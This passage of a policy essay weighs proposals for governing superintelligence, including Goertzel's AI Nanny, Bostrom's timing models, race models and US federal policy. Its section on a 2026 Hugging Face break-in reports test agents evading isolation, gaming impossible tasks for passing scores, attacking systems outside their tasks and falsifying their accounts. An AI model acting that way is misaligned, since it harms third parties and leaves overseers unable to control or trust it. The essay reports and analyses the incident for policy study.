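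Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the most damaging technical objection. According to GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, they argued in 2012 that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel's own goals for the nanny partly support their argument. To avoid what a strong majority would oppose "if they knew", the nanny would have to predict the judgements of better-informed people, which is the first step in extrapolated volition. It would also have to understand what people value besides staying alive in order to abolish involuntary death without confining everyone indoors.

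The nanny would avoid the problem of keeping its goals intact through repeated redesigns, because it would hardly redesign itself. Goertzel thought this made it far easier to build, and he may have been right. But it would still need a good grasp of human values, and a mistake about them would affect everyone, because the nanny would already control the robots.

He also thought the difficulty would depend on the kind of AI. A nanny would be fairly easy to make from a system with explicitly written goals, such as his own OpenCog, and harder if the designers didn't understand well how their machine worked inside. He was thinking of copies of the human brain, but the warning applies equally to today's trained models.

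### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom made a similar demand for surveillance without assuming that anyone builds a superhuman AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physics doesn't allow this, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists did the work.

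Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't police people closely enough to prevent actions that nearly everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to make states cooperate when it matters most, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

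The police would have to stop almost every attempt. Suppose only one person in ten million would set off a homemade nuclear bomb. In a world of 8 billion, that is 800 people. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, there would still be about eight explosions. For a 90 per cent chance of no explosions, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 7,600, assuming the attempts are independent.

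To reach that standard, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that, at about $140 per person a year, constant surveillance of the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

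Goertzel did not recommend building the AI Nanny at once. He considered it an open question whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought nobody should be confident that it was false. He also thought that surveillance of individuals would not be enough if the danger came from governments, for instance because a new weapon gave an advantage to whoever struck first, and that only effective global governance could deal with that danger.

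Bostrom's estimate suggests that money isn't the main obstacle to a system like Goertzel's. The two schemes differ most in who enforces the rules. Human officers can refuse an order or tell a journalist what they have seen, and the nanny's robots would do neither. But human officers also bring the ambition and spite that Goertzel expected a machine to lack.

### Freedom under a kind master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that the arrival of the nanny, or any other friendly superintelligence, would be a disaster even if it never harmed anyone. He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the best-known modern philosopher of republicanism, which holds that a person with a master is not free, even if the master is good.

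Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. For example, a landlord may be able to evict a tenant at any time without giving a reason. The landlord is fond of her and never would, but she still thinks twice before complaining about the boiler. Pettit would call her unfree because the landlord has this power over her, even though she is free on the more familiar "negative" view of liberty, since nobody is stopping her from doing anything.

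Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator even if it interfered only for people's own good, because the reason for the interference matters less than whether people can stop it. Laws can restrict citizens without dominating them, but only because citizens can challenge the laws in public debate and, in the last resort, overthrow the government.

Sparrow grants that AI can be a useful tool as an executive that only asks people what they want and carries it out. But a ruler who listens to arguments can also ignore them, and most people who worry about friendly AI do so because they expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people would depend on its continued willingness to listen.

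Pettit adds an "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, much as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans without wondering how it would react. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

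If Sparrow is right, a friendliness-first regime sets the wrong condition for building superhuman AI. Even a perfect proof that an AI will treat people well would not show that people could stop it if they changed their minds about what treating them well means. Unconstrained development is no better, since it might produce an AI with the same power over people but without the proof.

### An expiry date, a veto and fixed goals

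Goertzel's nanny has a time limit, and free societies sometimes grant emergency powers for a fixed period. The Roman republic normally gave its dictators six months. That worked as long as other Romans could enforce the limit, until Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Only the nanny could enforce its own limit. Goertzel also wanted it to hand control to a more intelligent AI, not to the people it had been looking after, so they would not regain control when its term ended. When critics asked what would happen if people learned to build a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years, he replied that they could enjoy themselves for the other 180. Sparrow thinks kind treatment in the meantime is not enough.

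A real human veto would be a better answer. The nanny would only predict what people would oppose, so in practice it would cast the veto on their behalf. The protection would also be weak, because if a "strong majority" means two-thirds, the nanny could go ahead with something that 60 per cent of humanity opposed. A real veto would need an off switch that the nanny could neither disable nor talk people out of using. Whoever held the switch would have great power over everyone else, so they would have to answer to the public. A more effective veto would also make the nanny worse at the policing Goertzel wanted it for, because a government planning something dangerous would try to switch it off first.

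Sparrow admits that an AI with fixed goals, certain never to want to hurt anyone, strains republican intuitions. But he holds that people would still be at its mercy, because it could hurt them if it wanted to. People would be free only if its design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence this way, or that a machine with such limits would count as a real agent.

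There is little difference between an AI that never will abuse its power and one that never could when the AI is a program whose design fixes its goals. The gatekeeper on the water tank has the power to flood the houses, but nobody would say that it dominates the people inside. If anyone does, it is the engineers who wrote its rule. Fixed goals might likewise protect people from arbitrary decisions by the machine but leave them subject to the decisions of its programmers. A constitution also binds later generations, but they can usually amend it. Under fixed goals, the programmers' understanding of human interests would remain in force even after everyone had come to think it mistaken.

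In *Freedom, AI and God* (2025), the philosopher Morgan Luck replies that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad, and compares it to being dominated by God. On the traditional view, God can interfere with anyone at any moment and no human can overrule him, yet many believers find this comforting. If domination were always a disaster, they ought to hope that God does not exist.

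The comparison with God shows that domination need not outweigh everything else, but it is less reassuring about machines. Believers hold that God is good by nature, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on the skill and honesty of the company that trained it. Believers also don't think anybody decided to create God, so they have no one to blame for being ruled. People who install an AI ruler, however, impose it on neighbours who would have refused.

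Domination also comes in degrees, and much of humanity already lives with some of it. A small country beside a nuclear power survives partly because its neighbour chooses to leave it alone. Sparrow himself accepts that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. If the alternative were extinction, most people would probably accept a kind master. On his argument, a plan that subjects people to domination does them serious harm even if it succeeds, and the usual calculation of survival odds leaves that harm out.

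### Do the laboratories plan a handover?

In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue openly about whether they were building such a master. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that a "silent consensus" in the industry expected machines to replace people as the driving force of society. He said most people who shared this view thought the change was inevitable but not necessarily good. Ball detested the idea and thought its adherents had misjudged the pace. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The Harvard Crimson reports that he also conceded that many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. Ball published the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent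 Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) discusses the same outlook under the name "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would tell an AI found to be fully aligned to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented. Nobody has good figures on how common the view is. Teslo has put support at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, but had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay, so the figure is best read as an impression.

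The dispute became personal on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their supporters compare this to driving much less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several of Amodei's remarks. He had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and had suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

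Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of using phrases about human control for commercial advantage while building much the same products. His stated position is close to that of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

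Amodei's distinction is sound for any single task, but a handover could happen one task at a time. Imagine a finance minister who relies on AI to draft the budget, forecast its effects, detect fraud and answer Parliament's questions. She still signs everything, but if nobody in her ministry could do or understand the work without the AI, her power to refuse is mostly a formality. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. On Pettit's account, the question is whether people could still reverse the handover, regardless of whether anyone intended it.

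Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from his writing and from other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), and doubted that the 2023 slide had been through full corporate approval. His more serious complaint was that leaders across the industry know people don't want a handover but have no stable alternative to offer. The only plan he knew of that avoided a handover and wasn't at least as bad was not to build superintelligence.

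The computer scientist Boaz Barak has sketched an alternative in which people use well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Mowshowitz thought it excellent of its kind, but Barak himself says that the present course will not lead to it. His scheme also requires a cap on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know how to impose one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further than most statements by AI companies. In it, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This comes closer to answering Sparrow than any promise of friendliness, because it would restrict the AI's power as well as its motives, provided that somebody could enforce the limit, including against OpenAI.

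None of this gives the public a say. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that no one voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that no one would if given the chance. The first claim is true of every company involved, whatever its leaders think about handovers, but the second is a guess.

### Goertzel's own course

Goertzel called his article on the nanny a "call to brains", and he soon put more effort into other ideas. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, which he wrote with Joel Pitt in 2012, does not put any single machine in charge. He and Pitt wanted developers to give an AI a stable hierarchy of goals and to teach it ethics through long interaction with people, somewhat as parents teach a child. They wanted people to stay closely involved in the first stages of its self-improvement and to keep those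 stages slow. They also wanted developers to create a community of AIs that support one another's good behaviour, and to advance the theory of machine ethics along with the machines.

Their last recommendation was to build advanced AI sooner rather than later. They reasoned that the same ideas would develop more slowly on the weaker computers of 2012, giving people more time to react. Yudkowsky had a similar reason for hurrying in 2001. The chance to develop AI on weak computers has largely gone now that companies have enormous computing power. Goertzel later founded SingularityNET, a network for AI services that no single company is meant to control. Turchin and colleagues group it with schemes in which AI is spread widely and has no will of its own, which is almost the opposite of an AI Nanny.

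When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Goertzel attacked him within two days. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) concedes that the risks are real and that developers are proceeding without adequate care. But he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism. In his theory of why this happens, every mind has to balance a drive to preserve its own identity against a drive to go beyond what it has been. Evil arises when either drive becomes excessive, usually in a struggle over scarce resources, and this can happen to a company, a nation or a group of people and AIs as easily as to a person. He infers that the world doesn't divide into good and bad people, and that getting AI into "the right hands" is the wrong aim.

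That is a good reason not to let a few laboratories decide the pace by themselves, and an even better reason not to build an AI nanny, which would put the whole world under a single authority. It is a weak objection to slowing down, because the motives of the people who ask for a delay don't determine whether the delay would help. Goertzel made a stronger objection in 2011, when he predicted that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

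## Leaving development to the market: United States federal policy since 2025

The White House now uses much the same argument about China to justify not slowing AI down. On 13 September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for a slowdown, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Since January 2025 his administration has left decisions about building and releasing AI mostly to the companies. Because most of the leading developers are American, this policy is the closest thing to a real trial of unconstrained development.

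### What the federal government did

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had never required official approval for a release, so the government lost a source of information but no power to block a model. But if officials don't know what a company is training, they can hardly judge whether it is dangerous.

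In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 proposals, mainly for removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and selling American AI abroad. It also encouraged companies to publish their models' weights. The White House promised research into how models work internally, and asked an office in the Commerce Department to test leading models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers take part voluntarily. The White House conceded that experts often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, but treated this as a reason to fund research and did not propose holding models back in the meantime.

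The House of Representatives and the president have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 was still in force a year later.

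Supporters of an override reasonably complain that a small company would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules, and that a large state can in effect make policy for the whole country. A federal safety law that replaced state laws would address this complaint, but the ten-year ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake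 the United States, and he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) said Congress was divided and inactive, and thought it unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. Two weeks later the White House announced the voluntary accord that Trump called morally binding.

Relying on a smart president is a weak safeguard. Companies can't prepare for a standard that exists only in one person's judgement, and voters may elect someone less careful before the first superintelligence is ready.

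### What still limits developers

The federal government still constrains AI development through export controls, but these hold back foreign developers and hardly affect what an American company may build at home. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump's administration has loosened these controls in places. In December 2025, for example, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

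A July 2025 order also allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. The government therefore specifies some of an AI's values, but only for AI it buys.

General law still applies to AI companies. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm it blames on ChatGPT, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The claims include negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless, and strict liability, which can make a company pay even if it was careful. Criminal law fits AI less well. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and it is unclear how it applies to a break-in by AI agents that nobody told to attack.

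Federal policy is still close to unconstrained development, because none of these constraints requires a company to show that a superintelligence is safe before building it.

### The case for letting developers decide

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, set out the general principle in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they appear, while officials who try to prevent every imaginable disaster will also prevent many of the best outcomes, and nobody will notice the lost inventions. Thierer often cites the internet, which the American government left largely to private companies in the 1990s.

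Thierer makes an exception for harm that is likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Human extinction would be irreversible, so much of the dispute is about how likely it is and who bears the burden of proof. Requiring proof of friendliness before building puts that burden on the developer, while Thierer's rule puts it on critics, who would have to make a compelling case against a machine that nobody has built yet.

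The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued more fiercely for leaving AI to the market in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central authority can gather all the knowledge scattered among the people it governs. Hibbard's draft law supports this argument, since Congress would have imposed a method of making AI friendly that Hibbard later rejected. Andreessen adds that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

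Hayek meant knowledge that somebody already has, such as what a shopkeeper knows about local customers. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but they don't know how a superhuman model would behave, and they profit from going ahead. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker one to let them decide alone.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, named control by a single entity as AI's biggest risk in an August 2026 essay, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) reports that he wants everyone to have superintelligence, partly through models with published weights, and warns against "government tyranny" over AI. He would give the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and fix security flaws, but would not delay the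 public release. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* reports that he also rejects the idea that AI systems or a small group of experts should decide what is best for society.

Zuckerberg's plan is almost the opposite of Goertzel's AI Nanny. If many people have powerful AI, a dangerous system will face others of similar strength, and no one system can easily rule everybody. The plan works best against threats that defenders can counter quickly. If a criminal can use AI to find a hole in a bank's software, the bank can use AI to find and close it first. The plan works much less well against a new virus, since vaccinating billions of people takes far longer than releasing the virus.

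Competition might not last either, because few companies can afford to train the leading models. Meta itself has accepted a check on releases. Its independent board will now approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether the company has met them, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. This is a private safety test that Meta is free to abandon.

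### What delay costs

Andreessen doesn't explain how to weigh the lives lost to delay against those a faulty AI might take. Bostrom (2026) tries to in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a friendly superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

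In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let *x* be the probability that launching it immediately kills everybody. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

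The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that an average person has a yearly death rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. Expected life after a wait of *t* years is then

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

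The first part is the number of years a person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is greatest if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). The table applies this rule, and its waiting times match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

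| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 50 per cent down to 45. Waiting that year is worthwhile because it removes five percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year removes only one point, and waiting loses more lives than it saves. When safety research is very slow, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

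Few people would accept those odds, and some of Bostrom's refinements to his model explain why. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, which suggests that they value the next few decades more than distant centuries. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, and the risk stays at 50 per cent, the best choice in the model changes from launching immediately to never launching. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best choice changes back to launching immediately. These large reversals make the model a poor guide to when to launch, though it shows clearly which assumptions matter.

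Leaving out future generations affects the result of Bostrom's model most. Suppose someone cares only about humanity's long-term survival, that superintelligence would end all other threats to it, and that those threats carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year until then. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the risk is just under 1 per cent. With the same AI risk and rate of progress, the best time in Bostrom's model is after eight months. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total extinction risk when AI is more dangerous than other threats, and to increase it when other threats are worse.

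In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues against Bostrom that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction for the chance to live a thousand years, and that many care about future generations. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He is less fair when he treats Bostrom's paper as a recommendation to rush, since Bostrom says it does not by itself support any particular policy. The objection about consent also counts against American policy, because a company can take the risk for everyone without even asking American voters.

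Bostrom favours a pause in many cases, provided it comes late, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reason is that researchers can learn far more about safety once they have the system to examine. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year for the five years before the system is ready, then at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year. The best policy in that scenario is to pause once the system is ready, for about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent and for 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent.

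Safety tests can improve on a fixed pause because developers can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In a version of his model where the tests cannot tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, they still help, but only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails a test.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, leaving people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might exempt the armed forces, or move the work to less careful countries. Chips might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He therefore likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on safety work, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. Federal policy allows a company to do this. But he doubts there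 is much lead to use, because it is unclear who is ahead and the gap is only a few months.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to show how few precautions a team with a narrow lead can take without falling behind. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

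A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so that is also what it can expect to gain by overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

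*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the runner-up, so its safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. With this lead, the leader takes full precautions only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

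More competitors make matters worse, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

This is a serious problem for the argument that many developers will keep one another in check. Competition may prevent any one company from ruling the others, but it may also push all of them to take more risks. Knowing each other's progress can also increase the risks they take. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own, but 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

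The percentages come from a model of a race, and real races differ from it in several ways. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams may have only vague information about each other, or hate some rivals more than others. Their model also has one race, one winner and one disaster, so nobody can learn from a smaller accident first. It leaves out courts, regulators and customers who prefer reliable products. In real races, some safety work also makes an AI more useful, because a business won't pay for one that ignores instructions. Teams can also publish methods that make their rivals safer.

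Enmity is probably the hardest number to estimate. The head of a company would presumably much rather see a competitor succeed than have everyone die. If so, enmity between companies is low, and a modest lead may be enough for full safety. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests much greater enmity between countries. A government that tells its developers they must not lose to China under any circumstances gives them a reason to cut precautions.

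### The break-in at Hugging Face

Garekar's serious incident had arguably already happened. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

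OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that proved impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored their work. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked, agents had falsified small parts of their account of what they did.

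The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of them. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit that a worry that harsh criticism would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again influenced some of their drafting decisions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without a law requiring companies to admit investigators, the public learns only what those companies agree to show.

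The incident is weak evidence that federal policy caused the danger. Biden's order required companies to report their tests, but it did not specify how to contain the agents being tested. A rule against releasing unsafe models might not have helped either, because the attack came from a test inside the company. A standard for containing AI during tests might have prevented the attack, but federal policy left containment to OpenAI.

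The Hugging Face attack counts more heavily against the idea that developers can repair faults as they appear. OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A more capable system might hide its actions better and leave no victim able to report them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

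### Can the courts do the work?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, and that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

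Supporters of the market can fairly present this as their system at work, since a public official used general laws, rather than a special AI law, to sue a company over alleged harm. Even the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed would mostly have spared such laws. OpenAI also told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

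The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a judge counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge counted a million misled users, the penalties would be $5 billion.

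Even very large penalties can't properly deter a company from risking catastrophe, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion, or nothing if the catastrophe would kill everyone, so it has far too little reason to be careful.

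The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages in proportion to the catastrophe the company risked. The incident at Hugging Face is the kind of case he has in mind, since the damage was limited, with Hugging Face reporting that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Weil's remedy would give companies a reason to be careful before a disaster, but courts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the remedy can work only if small accidents come first.

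Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. If he wins, a judge in San Francisco may set rules for how the company contains its agents. A judge is likely to know less about AI than a specialist agency, so this should trouble anyone who opposes regulation because officials know too little about AI. The order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep testing their agents as before.

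## One government-led project to build superintelligence

A government that merged the leading AI developers into a single project could set the rules for all of them, and no American rival would be left to undermine those rules. If Bonta wins his case, by comparison, the court will change how one company tests its AI. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. Supporters of a modern version want a state or an alliance to gather the best researchers and the most powerful computers at secured sites, and to stop hostile countries from building superintelligence of their own.

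### The proposal and what came of it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, calls it insane to let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change minds in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The companies might remain private contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are. He expected the project to be under way by 2028 and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

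One of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a government-led project is that spies could steal a model's weights, so a company with poor security may in effect be building superintelligence for China. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such a project, Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a determined foreign intelligence service without the government's help.

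His other main reason is that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather trust courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these have restrained American governments for centuries. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, since Congress as a whole did not know about the original Manhattan Project. Close allies would join the work, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

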